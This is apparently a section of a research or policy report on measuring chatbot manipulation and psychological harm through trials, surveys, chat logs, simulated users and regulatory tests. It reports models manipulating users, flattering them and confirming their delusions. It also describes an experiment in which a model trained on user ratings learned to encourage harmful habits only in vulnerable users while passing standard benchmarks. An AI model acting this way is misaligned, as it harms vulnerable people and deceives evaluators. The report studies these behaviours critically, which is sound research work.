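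With only six models, each comparison between two environments is rough, but an average so close to zero does not support a general manipulation score. The causes of manipulation also varied. Instructions and binding incentives mattered most when a model could gain by misrepresenting what it would do later, while task difficulty mattered most when it could gain by misrepresenting a fact. A tester who varied only the instructions would have missed much of the problem in the second kind of task.

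Persuasion trials measure the effect on people directly. Akbulut and colleagues summarise large recent experiments in which AI models shifted political opinions, sometimes more effectively than human persuaders working for a reward. In one set of trials, the amount of factual content in the replies affected persuasion more than model size or personalisation did. Voters in the US, Canada and Poland also responded to relevant facts and evidence. However, another study found that messages matched to a person's psychological profile were more persuasive, so the importance of personalisation remains disputed.

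If factual arguments account for much of a model's persuasiveness, a high persuasion score mostly reflects conduct that Article 5 permits. A chatbot that persuades someone to get a flu vaccination would score well on efficacy whether it used accurate evidence or invented statistics. Efficacy becomes evidence of manipulation only after someone has examined how the model achieved it, and that examination raises the same disagreements over cues.

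DeepMind's study faces the same difficulty, and the researchers acknowledge it by calling their measure "persuasive efficacy" instead of manipulative efficacy. It would have helped to add a condition in which the chatbot disclosed its goal and argued for it honestly. Any extra effect of a covert, manipulative chatbot compared with the honest one would be much closer to manipulation as the law defines it.

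Smaller studies have begun to look at what happens after the conversation. In *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026), a controlled study of 120 people, appeals to authority had the strongest effect, and people took longest to recover from them. DeepMind's eight cues don't include authority, so its judge would not have counted a reply that used only this technique. The study is small and its finding needs replicating, but it shows how a fixed list of cues can miss an effective technique.

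### What DeepMind's toolkit can establish

DeepMind presents its work as evidence that manipulation can be measured. King calls the published materials the "first empirically validated toolkit" for measuring this kind of manipulation in the real world, but cautions that behaviour in a controlled laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

The claim is right in an important respect. The finance results are far too large to be chance, and other researchers can repeat the procedure on another model. A company could use it to check whether a safeguard reduces manipulative cues, or whether a new version changes people's investments more than the old one. A regulator could use it as evidence that a system can distort decisions, and the Commission treats that capability as sufficient for that element of Article 5. People randomly assigned to a chat made very different choices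 from those assigned to a set of cards, which is hard to reconcile with the view that manipulation is too subjective to study at all.

A certificate would also need limits, and nobody has decided whether cues in 8.8 per cent of replies are acceptable or how many flipped beliefs are too many. DeepMind's safety framework includes a threshold for harmful manipulation, which King describes as exploratory. The threshold refers to capabilities that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically, in ways that could lead to severe harm, and King gives no figure for it.

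The choice of test could also decide the result. A company that tested Gemini 3 Pro only on the health task, without explicit steering, could have reported that the chatbot was no more persuasive than a set of cards, but it would have found a serious problem with the same model if it had used only the finance task.

Under the Code of Practice, a signatory can do without independent external evaluators if its new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the old one, within a small margin, on the relevant light-weight benchmarks. Zaman and colleagues' results imply that a model that manipulates less than its predecessor in a negotiation may manipulate more when it sells investments, so whether it meets this condition for manipulation can depend on which benchmarks count as relevant.

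## Psychological effects: what trials, surveys and chat logs can show

An experiment on manipulation can end when the participant signs a petition or bets a dollar. Psychological harm usually takes longer to appear, and people's moods change for many reasons unrelated to chatbots. Researchers have looked for it in randomised trials, surveys and chat logs, while clinicians have described individual patients and testers have posed as people in distress. Much of the public argument comes from confusing these methods, for instance by treating a count of distressed users as a count of users whose distress was caused by a chatbot.

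### Assigned use and chosen use

The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI jointly ran one of the first large trials. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports that 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT over four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They then measured loneliness, time spent with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use. According to MIT Media Lab's *Affective Use and Emotional Wellbeing in ChatGPT*, participants reported these outcomes themselves, and the researchers had registered their plan in advance.

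The assigned conditions had no significant effect on any outcome. But participants who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in.

Random assignment supports only the first of these results. It makes the groups alike at the start, apart from chance, so a later difference probably comes from the assigned condition. But nobody assigned people to long or short use, so those who were already unhappy may have talked to the chatbot more. Adjusting for loneliness on the first day would not account for a relationship that broke down in the second week.

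The lack of an effect also applies only to differences between kinds of use, because everyone in the trial used the chatbot and no group went without it. If all the versions had made people lonelier by the same amount, comparing them would have shown no effect.

### Warm, flattering and absent chatbots

Later trials changed the chatbot's behaviour more sharply. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity in steps, like a dose, to make five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that joked, claimed to have feelings and sought friendship.

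The warm versions made people more attached. On a 100-point scale, their users were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, than users of the cold versions. But Kirk and colleagues found no discernible difference in emotional health, a combined score for depression, anxiety and general wellbeing. They estimated the difference at 0.00 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). The standard deviation measures how much people differ from one another, and a change of 0.1 would move someone in the middle of a group past about 4 per cent of the others.

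The researchers also looked for participants who came to want the chatbot more over the month while liking it less, a pattern known from addiction. They found it in 23 per cent of participants, and calculated that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more would show it. They call this figure the "number needed to harm", a term from medicine. "Harm" seems too strong a word, because the pattern is based on changes in a few ratings and is not a diagnosis. The researchers measured wanting by participants' sadness at the end of conversations, which rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot anyway.

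Flattery from an AI may make people less satisfied with their real-world social contact. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to use no AI or to discuss personal matters over three weeks with an AI that agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them. Those with the agreeable version rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 for the neutral version, though they spent no less time with other people. The researchers had labelled the satisfaction measure exploratory, so the result needs repeating.

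In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles, and 55 per cent chose to continue with the agreeable one. In Kirk's trial, people found a moderately warm version the most appealing, and it also produced the most attachment. A company that tests its chatbot by asking users which version they prefer may therefore select the one these researchers worry about.

A Stanford team reversed the usual design by taking AI away from people who already used it. For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues recruited 625 American ChatGPT users and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for one day or fourteen days. A browser extension blocked 36 services. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for work and other practical tasks, and only 3 per cent of the conversations collected concerned relationships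 or personal reflection.

The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group by 0.10 standard deviations, and saw more people in person. Emotional state and general wellbeing did not change significantly. Some participants wrote that they had asked relatives or colleagues for things they would otherwise have asked AI for, such as recipes. If this explains the result, an assistant can leave people lonelier even when they don't treat it as a friend, and a safety test that covers only companion chatbots would miss that effect.

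Several things weaken the result. Participants knew that they had given up AI and may have expected to socialise more. The study also excluded anyone too attached to AI to give it up for $40 a week. By the end of the fortnight, 14 per cent of the two-week group had dropped out, compared with 26 per cent of the one-day group. If the dropouts in both groups had fared better than those who stayed, by half a standard deviation, the higher dropout rate in the one-day group would make that group look about 0.06 standard deviations lonelier by comparison, which is over half the reported effect. Zhao and colleagues reweighted the results to allow for dropout and got similar estimates, but reweighting can use only what they had measured about the people who left.

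Two weeks after the trial, the gap in loneliness between the two groups was 0.16, although their ChatGPT use no longer differed significantly among participants who shared their usage records. People may have kept up the habit of asking friends. But fewer participants answered the follow-up, so dropout could also explain some of this.

All these trials report averages, which hide rare but severe harm. If one participant in 1,000 had a breakdown that lowered their score by three standard deviations, the group's average would fall by only 0.003 standard deviations, far too little for Kirk's trial to detect. Counting such breakdowns directly would take many more people than any of these trials had.

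### Evidence of benefit

Some chatbots help some people. Michael Heinz and colleagues tested a generative AI therapy chatbot on adults with clinically significant depression or anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms*, reports that users' symptoms improved more than those of people on a waiting list. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* describes a controlled study in which users of the companion app Replika were less lonely than the comparison group at one, three and five months. The comparison group had access to counselling and health education, which makes the result more convincing.

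It is easy to show a benefit over a waiting list, because people on the list get no attention and know it. The benefit often shrank when researchers gave the comparison group something to do. Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues assigned 296 first-term university students to chat daily for two weeks with a supportive chatbot or a randomly chosen fellow student, or to write a short journal entry, according to beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Only the chats with a fellow student had a significant effect on loneliness, 404 Media reports.

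*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. *CoMPASS* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for companion-like behaviour, cites two studies with more favourable results, in which chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did.

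These results may all be correct. A depressed adult facing a months-long wait for a therapist could gain a lot from a chatbot built for treatment. A new student who texts a chatbot instead of meeting her neighbours could be slightly worse off. The net effect of a general product would depend on how many users resemble each of them, and no trial has recruited the actual mix of users.

### Loneliness as cause and effect

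Surveys could help with that mix, but the answers depend heavily on the question. About half of American adults and 64 per cent of teenagers use chatbots, according to a 2026 Pew survey cited in the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026). Nearly a fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 used one for mental health advice in 2025, according to *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress. *AI Risk Assessment* (2025), from the advocacy group Common Sense Media, reports that three in four teenagers use AI for companionship, counting emotional support and mental health conversations as companionship. Among Kirk's British participants, a third had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year, but only 4 per cent did so daily.

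Surveys also regularly find that heavy users are lonelier. An invented example shows how this could happen even if chatbots had no effect on anyone. In a group of 1,000 people, 200 are lonely. Half of the lonely people use a chatbot heavily, for company, and so do 10 per cent of the rest. That gives 180 heavy users, of whom 100, or 56 per cent, are lonely. Of the other 820 people, 100 are lonely, or 12 per cent. A newspaper could correctly report that heavy users are more than four times as likely to be lonely.

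Surveying the same people repeatedly helps to show whether feeling isolated or using chatbots came first. Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn followed more than 2,000 people over twelve months. According to PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, people who felt more isolated tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later, and people who used chatbots more in this way tended to feel more isolated later. The researchers also asked about events such as moving house or breaking up so they could account for them.

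This is better evidence than a single survey, and it suggests that loneliness and chatbot use each increase the other. But it can't rule out an unmeasured cause that develops over months. For example, someone becoming depressed might start talking to a chatbot at night and later stop seeing friends, but they would have stopped seeing friends even if they had written in a diary instead.

Repeated surveys also need questions that stay the same. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, twice and found that sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing through less contact with people. In the first round, users picked one main purpose for using the app. The researchers realised that many had several, so the second round asked users to rate each purpose separately. The new question is better, but a user who chose "entertainment"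 in the first round and rated companionship highly in the second may not have changed.

### Distress in chat logs

Companies can examine what users actually wrote, which gives them evidence that surveys cannot provide. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 per cent show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15 per cent may be unusually attached to the chatbot. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* pairs the psychosis figure with the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI's chief executive had reported. With that many users, the percentages imply about 560,000 people a week in the first group and about 1.2 million in each of the other two, with some people in more than one group.

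These figures don't measure how much harm ChatGPT causes. A log begins when someone opens the app, and a man who writes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts may have believed it for years. The chatbot could have made him worse, calmed him or had no effect. To estimate how many crises ChatGPT adds, researchers would have to compare its users with similar people who don't use it, but those people leave no logs, so their distress can't be measured in the same way. Logs also don't show why a user stopped writing, and she may have recovered or be in hospital.

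The log does record how the chatbot replied. OpenAI estimated that a model update had reduced replies that fell short of its own standards by 65 to 80 per cent, depending on the type of conversation. Clinicians who judged whether replies were acceptable agreed with one another 71 to 77 per cent of the time. Two people deciding by coin toss would agree half the time, so the clinicians' agreement was better than chance but modest. A company close to a pass mark could probably find one clinician who would pass it and another who would fail it.

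*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, looked for signs that a chatbot was distorting people's beliefs or choices. The researchers used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a person disempowered if their beliefs are false, or if their judgements or actions don't fit their own values. Because a transcript seldom reveals someone's values, they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment.

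The most common severe type was the potential to distort reality, which appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1,100 of the 1.5 million. In some of these, Claude agreed with users who believed they were under surveillance or were prophets. The severe category also includes fabricated information, so the figure covers more than delusions. Moderate or severe potential of any type appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1 per cent of those about software.

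OpenAI's 0.07 per cent and Anthropic's 0.076 per cent are close but measure different things. OpenAI counted users over a week and looked for signs of illness in what they wrote. Anthropic's study, by Sharma and colleagues, counted single conversations and looked at what the exchange might do to the user. A person who had forty conversations in a week would appear once in OpenAI's figure and up to forty times in Anthropic's.

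In 0.048 per cent of conversations, Sharma and colleagues found signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief, for instance by acting on it. They consider this a minimum because people who come to harm may never return to mention it, but classifier errors could also have inflated the figure. In validation, over 95 per cent of the classifier's ratings fell within one severity level of a human's rating, but an error of one level can still count a moderate case as severe. When true cases are rare, a few such mistakes can noticeably raise the total.

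Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower them. Among rated conversations, the share with such potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers don't know whether this was because of changes in the models, the users or which users gave ratings.

### Why most flagged users are not in crisis

Suppose a company wants to find every user in crisis. It has a million users, and 0.07 per cent of them, or 700, are in crisis. Its classifier catches 90 per cent of those users (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 99 per cent of everyone else (its specificity). The 0.07 per cent comes from an OpenAI estimate, and the other figures are invented.

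| | In crisis | Not in crisis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 630 | 9,993 | 10,623 |
| Not flagged | 70 | 989,307 | 989,377 |
| All users | 700 | 999,300 | 1,000,000 |

Only 630 of the 10,623 flagged users, about 6 per cent, are true cases. The classifier is good, but people not in crisis outnumber those in crisis by more than 1,400 to one, so wrongly flagging 1 per cent of them produces far more flags than the true cases do. OpenAI makes the same point in a footnote, using the example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000.

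Whether it is acceptable for only 6 per cent of flags to be right depends on what the company does after flagging someone. Showing a helpline number to 9,993 people who don't need it does little harm, but sending the police to their homes would do a lot. If the company raised the specificity to 99.99 per cent and still caught 630 cases, it would wrongly flag only about 100 people, and 86 per cent of flags would be right.

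Using flags to estimate how common crises are is harder. The classifier flags 1.06 per cent of users, fifteen times the true rate. An analyst who knows its error rates can correct for this:

prevalence = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the values above, the formula gives 0.07 per cent again. But suppose the true specificity is 99.05 per cent and the analyst believes it is 99 per cent. The classifier then flags 1.012 per cent of users, and the formula gives 0.014 per cent, a fifth of the real figure. A validation set of a few thousand conversations could easily miss this 0.05 percentage point error in specificity. A regulator who set a limit on the share of users in crisis would largely be testing the company's classifier.

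### Case reports and simulated patients

Press reports and clinical accounts describe people who became deluded or harmed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*, mentions a 16-year-old Californian whose parents are suing OpenAI over his suicide, and a 76-year-old who set out to visit an AI character developed by Meta and never came home.

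With the full transcript from a single case, a psychiatrist can see whether the user or the chatbot first raised an idea, whether the chatbot agreed with it, and how the user's language changed over the following weeks. If the user's delusion fades when he stops using the chatbot and returns when he resumes, the evidence for a causal link is much stronger. Doctors use the same reasoning for suspected side effects of drugs. However, patients often stop because they have gone into hospital, where they also get medication and sleep, so it may be unclear whether stopping, the medication or the sleep helped.

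A collection of cases cannot show how often the harm occurs. Suppose one person in 5,000 develops psychosis for the first time each year for reasons unconnected with AI. Among 800 million users, that would be 160,000 people a year, many of whom would have long, strange conversations with a chatbot as they fell ill. A hundred published cases could therefore appear whether chatbots cause no extra psychosis or cause thousands of cases that nobody wrote up.

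An August 2026 review by Alexander Diel, John Torous, Pim Cuijpers and others reached a similar view, according to SmarterArticles' blog post *The Unproven Cure* (2026). The researchers searched 3,137 papers and kept 119 on the mental health harms of these chatbots. They listed 22 types of harm but concluded that much of the research is speculative, and that it is unclear how often problems such as sycophancy occur or how they affect users.

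In simulated-patient tests, a tester or a program plays someone in distress and scores the chatbot's replies, so researchers don't have to wait for real cases. *Teens Should Steer Clear of Using AI Chatbots for Mental Health* (Klein, 2025) reports that Common Sense Media and a Stanford University laboratory spent four months testing ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI this way. Common Sense Media rated the risk to teenagers who use them for mental health support "unacceptable", although it found that the chatbots had improved at handling explicit talk of suicide.

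A regulator could, for example, limit how many replies may confirm a delusion, and testing for this would have caught some of the worst replies in Anthropic's logs. But like the manipulation benchmarks, such a test measures only the chatbot's replies, not their effect on a person.

The scores don't measure frequency either, because testers choose hard cases on purpose. The users in *CoMPASS* have cut themselves off from other people and depend almost entirely on the chatbot, and the paper calls these behaviours extreme by design. OpenAI reports that its updated model met its standards in 92 per cent of a set of difficult mental health conversations, against 27 per cent for the previous version. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that OpenAI built such tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the older version was bound to score low. When clinicians compared the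 new model with the older GPT-4o on difficult mental health conversations, they counted 39 per cent fewer undesirable replies from the new model. That improvement is smaller, but it is probably a fairer measure.

### Borrowing from medical device trials

Medicine already tests products that act on people's minds, and software can pass these tests. *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?* (Moen, 2026), a status page from a mental health app company, reports that on 30 July 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared Motivista, a prescription program for the negative symptoms of schizophrenia, such as loss of motivation. Motivista does not hold conversations.

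GAO reported on 20 November 2026 that the FDA had not authorised any chatbot for mental health care. Two companies advertise that their chatbots have a designation for faster review, which does not guarantee authorisation. Some firms are running randomised trials. Experts told GAO that more high-quality studies are needed and that it is too early to replace professional care with any chatbot. Moen adds that an FDA advisory committee discussed such products in November 2025, and that the agency had published no guidance on them by late September 2026.

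The lack of an authorised product means that no regulator in the United States has yet checked a chatbot's psychological effects against an agreed standard. It doesn't show that chatbots are dangerous. Most are sold for general use, and their makers have nothing to submit because they claim no medical benefit.

A device trial can answer its question because its terms are set in advance. The maker states who the product is for and what it should do for them. Before starting, the researchers choose a comparison, a main outcome and a length of follow-up, and agree when they would stop early. During the trial, they record everything that goes wrong, whether or not they think the product caused it. A trial of a companion chatbot could do the same. It might randomly assign adults who want a companion app to the real product, a plainer version that doesn't express affection, or a six-month wait,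 and count how many in each group get clinically worse.

Such a trial could have a pass mark. Medical researchers often test whether a treatment is "non-inferior", meaning that it is not worse than the alternative by more than a margin they set beforehand. If a regulator allowed a fall of up to 0.1 standard deviations and required the whole confidence interval to lie within that limit, the warm chatbots in Kirk's trial would pass on emotional health, since the lower end of the interval was −0.05. Discussing emotional topics instead of politics would fail because the interval reached −0.11, even though the estimated effect was only −0.06.

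The same limit would give a different result with a different comparison. Kirk compared warm chatbots with cold ones, so a pass would show only that warmth does no extra damage on average. Zhao compared two weeks without AI with almost uninterrupted use, and people who kept using it ended up lonelier by 0.10, exactly the limit. Because the true effect could be larger than that estimate, ordinary ChatGPT use would fail. A regulator would have to decide whether the fair comparison for a chatbot is a less engaging chatbot, an evening with friends or an evening alone.

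Choosing the size of the margin also takes judgement. Doctors accept an antidepressant that makes some patients worse because it relieves an illness in others, and they can weigh the harm against the benefit. A companion app's maker promises company or fun, and there is no accepted way to decide how much loneliness in some users those benefits would justify.

Device trials also control who uses the product. Researchers often exclude people who are actively suicidal or psychotic, for good ethical reasons. If the product is then sold by prescription, doctors can keep it from similar patients. But anyone can download a companion app, so a certificate based on such a trial would cover only the users least likely to be seriously harmed.

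## How harm emerges through long use, large numbers and product changes

Even if psychologists agreed on how to measure harm from chatbots and a regulator set a limit, a harmful product could still pass a test before release. The harm may be too rare to appear among a few hundred participants, or benefits to other users may cancel it out in the average. It may develop only as the user and the chatbot respond to each other over weeks. The company may also change the product after the test.

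Researchers often call this kind of harm emergent, meaning that it appears over long use or in a large population but not in any single reply. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) uses the word more narrowly, for behaviour that appears only after several turns of conversation, and calls behaviour compositional if it becomes concerning only through repetition. Emergent harm is still knowable. Traffic jams are also emergent, since nobody could find one by inspecting each car, but engineers routinely measure and forecast them.

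### Rare harms and large numbers

Imagine a chatbot that doubles its users' yearly risk of some serious outcome, such as admission to a psychiatric hospital, from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent. Researchers usually design a trial to have 80 per cent power, which is the chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it is real. They also accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if there is no effect. The number of people needed in each group is then

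n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two risks, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for a 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power. The study would need about 23,500 people with the chatbot and 23,500 without, all followed for a year. The trial of warm and cold chatbots by Kirk and colleagues had 2,028 participants in total. If 100 million people use the product, the same rise in risk means 100,000 more admissions a year.

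Smaller effects need much larger studies to detect because the sample-size formula divides by the square of the difference between the groups. Detecting a rise from 0.1 to 0.11 per cent would take about 1.6 million people per group, although that rise would mean 10,000 more admissions among 100 million users.

A small trial can also miss the harm entirely. Among 1,000 users of this chatbot, the expected number of admissions is two, but there is a 14 per cent chance of seeing none. When no cases appear among n people, statisticians can rule out only risks above about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. For 1,000 people that is 0.3 per cent, so a trial with no admissions would be compatible with 300,000 admissions a year among 100 million users.

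A company can get enough people for the comparison through a staged release, in which it gives the new version to a random share of its users first and compares them with people who still have the old one. With a million people on each version, it would expect about 2,000 hospital admissions on the new version and 1,000 on the old, a difference far too large to be chance. But chat logs don't reliably record hospital admissions, so the company would have to ask users or obtain health records. By then, the new version would also have caused about 1,000 extra admissions, compared with about 24 in a trial of the minimum size.

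Testers need fewer people if they count something more common than hospital admissions, such as replies that endorse a delusion. They then need separate evidence that such replies lead to admissions.

### Gains and losses that cancel out

Suppose 1,000 people use a companion chatbot and researchers measure its effect on their wellbeing on a 100-point scale. Wellbeing rises by 1 point for 950 of them and falls by 19 points for the other 50. The average effect is zero, and a larger trial would only estimate that average more precisely.

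Researchers can find the harm if they suspect in advance who is vulnerable. Suppose the 50 people harmed all have a history of psychosis, and a trial includes 100 such people in each group. If scores typically vary by 20 points between people, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the loss would be about 13 to 25 points, well above zero. Without such a suspicion, the researchers might compare 40 different traits, and about two of the comparisons would look significant by chance. A trial also cannot settle whether a small gain for 950 people justifies a large loss for 50.

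Training on user feedback can make a model treat a vulnerable minority differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In therapy-style conversations, some users approved of replies that encouraged harmful habits, such as drug use. Even when these users made up only 2 per cent of the total, the model learned to recognise them from details of their background and encouraged their harmful habits, while giving everyone else proper advice. The trained model scored no differently from the original on standard benchmarks for sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery) and toxic language.

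A tester who tried that model with 50 randomly chosen users would have a 36 per cent chance of including no vulnerable ones. If one did appear, the tester could easily mistake a single bad conversation in 50 for a stray error. The experiment shows that such targeting can arise, but because it used simulated users and a small model, it gives little evidence of how often this happens in real products.

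### How replies change over a long conversation

Each message in a conversation with a chatbot depends on the ones before it. Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether his colleagues are talking about him, and it answers sympathetically that he may be picking up on something. He returns the next day with more evidence, and the chatbot, which has a record of his suspicions, discusses them in detail. Each reply might pass inspection on its own. A tester who submits only the opening question will never see the man's later messages, because he would not have written them without the earlier replies.

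This feedback can affect even a rational user. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a perfectly logical user who starts out undecided about a claim and talks to a chatbot for 100 rounds. The more often the chatbot was sycophantic, the more often the user became convinced of something false. When the chatbot was always sycophantic, this happened in half of the simulated conversations. The figure is not a forecast, because real people can also ask a friend or look something up.

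Studies of real conversations also suggest that a chatbot's effects can develop over time. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analyses chats in which people became deluded, and finds that users tended to have a stronger immediate influence towards delusion, while the chatbots' influence lasted longer. In *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (2026), 24 people spoke to a voice assistant with a memory in ten daily sessions. Those who felt that it remembered them tended to reveal more about themselves in the next session. Both studies report associations, which do not establish cause, and the second is small.

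These findings are the main argument for interactive evaluation, which tests a chatbot over many turns and ideally lets the other party react to its replies. One approach reuses real transcripts. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took 589 conversation histories from 18 people who had suffered delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. They stopped each transcript at a user's message, had a different model write the next reply, and used another model to score it for behaviours linked to delusions.

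When users expressed suicidal thoughts, 30.0 per cent of replies failed to discourage self-harm. With 350 earlier messages added to the history, the figure rose to 41.1 per cent. Longer histories had no clear effect on sycophancy. On the same material, the newer GPT-5.4 showed delusional behaviour in 15.6 per cent of cases, against 50.3 per cent for the older GPT-4o. The researchers picked these histories because they contained harmful replies, so none of the rates describes ordinary use.

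In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one a day, written as if by a man gradually developing psychosis. Four trained raters judged when each model began to treat his experiences as possible signs of illness.

| Model | First day it treated the messages as a clinical problem |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 7 |
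| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Never |

A two-week test would have given Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 the same result. Both GPT-5.1 models recognized the problem but never advised the man to step back from the chatbot. Haiku responded earliest, which was not necessarily best. Sterna and colleagues call its response "premature medicalization", and a man who is merely tired and stressed might well be alarmed to hear on the third day that he could be ill. Each model had only one such conversation, so another run might change the order.

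The number of messages is also a poor substitute for elapsed time. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, compare a user who mentions depressive thoughts ten times in one conversation with another who does so once a week for ten weeks. The first may be curious, while the second may be getting ill. A tester who runs ten weekly sessions in one afternoon could use the same words and miss this difference.

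Short tests can still screen out some bad products with little effort, but passing one is weak evidence of how a product will behave by the hundredth message. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark for undesirable behaviour in social conversation, continued 90 of its test conversations for three more exchanges with a simulated user. Models that broke its rules in the opening reply were more likely to break them later.

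### Can simulated users stand in for people?

Transcripts like those in *DelusionEval* contain the words of real people, but the user's messages stay the same whatever the new model replies. Even if the new model would have talked the user out of a belief at the fifth message, the sixth would still come from someone who held that belief. Testers can avoid this problem by having a language model play the user and respond to each reply.

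A simulated user may not react as a person would. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play airline and shop customers in 165 tasks that researchers normally give to simulated users. The team scored 31 simulators from 0 to 100 on how closely their behaviour and ratings matched the people's. The best simulator scored 76.0, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. More capable models were not reliably better at playing users.

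The simulated users were too cooperative. They gave all the relevant information at once, seldom complained about mistakes and rated the service more generously than people did, so the customer service system succeeded more often with them than with real customers. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports that simulated users are also more polite and ask more questions than real users, and that they are especially poor substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) notes that a language model used as a judge may favour its own output.

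None of these studies concerns people in distress, but the same faults could distort a mental health test in either direction. An obliging simulated user might accept the first suggestion to call a helpline, making the chatbot look safer than it is. One instructed to become more deluded might do so whatever the chatbot replied, making the chatbot look less safe than it is.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated user who agreed to call a crisis line, then reported being in an ambulance and finally in hospital, and kept chatting to ChatGPT throughout. Mitchell and colleagues warn that simulations become less realistic as they get longer, which is a serious weakness in a method for studying long use. They add that a simulator cannot reveal a risk absent from its training data.

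Testers can use simulated users to find bad replies and to check whether a new version produces fewer of them under identical conditions. They can't use them to establish how many real users will be harmed unless someone first shows that results from simulated users predict results from people.

### The tested version and the version in use

Kirgis and colleagues also found that a test result can go out of date within weeks. They ran 20-turn conversations with a simulated user on 14 themes, such as vaccine conspiracies and delusions of grandeur. In October 2025 they compared GPT-5's replies with results that team member Sam Paech had obtained in August for an earlier benchmark. Both tests used the same API, the connection that lets software use a model directly. The model showed roughly ten times as much bad behaviour as good in August and the reverse in October, although its name had not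 changed.

The app and the API gave different results too. GPT-4o behaved badly almost twice as often through the API as in the ChatGPT app, whereas GPT-5 was somewhat worse in the app. The sample was only 56 conversations, so the ratios are uncertain. The difference still matters because most researchers test through the API, while most people use the app. The app may add its own instructions (the system prompt), memory of earlier chats, safety filters and a router that sends sensitive messages to another model. A company can change any of these without retraining the model.

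Pi, Turkay and Bogiatzis-Gibbons (2025), in *Interactive AI and Human Behavior*, note that risk assessments usually take place before release or at fixed intervals, although the risks build up gradually as people use a system. An update can also have a larger effect than the company expects. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI prepared a ChatGPT update that it expected to be fairly subtle and did not announce in advance.

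### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, so flattering that OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the company's mistakes. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, adds details from interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

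OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a scoring system rates the model's answers and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and well liked. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

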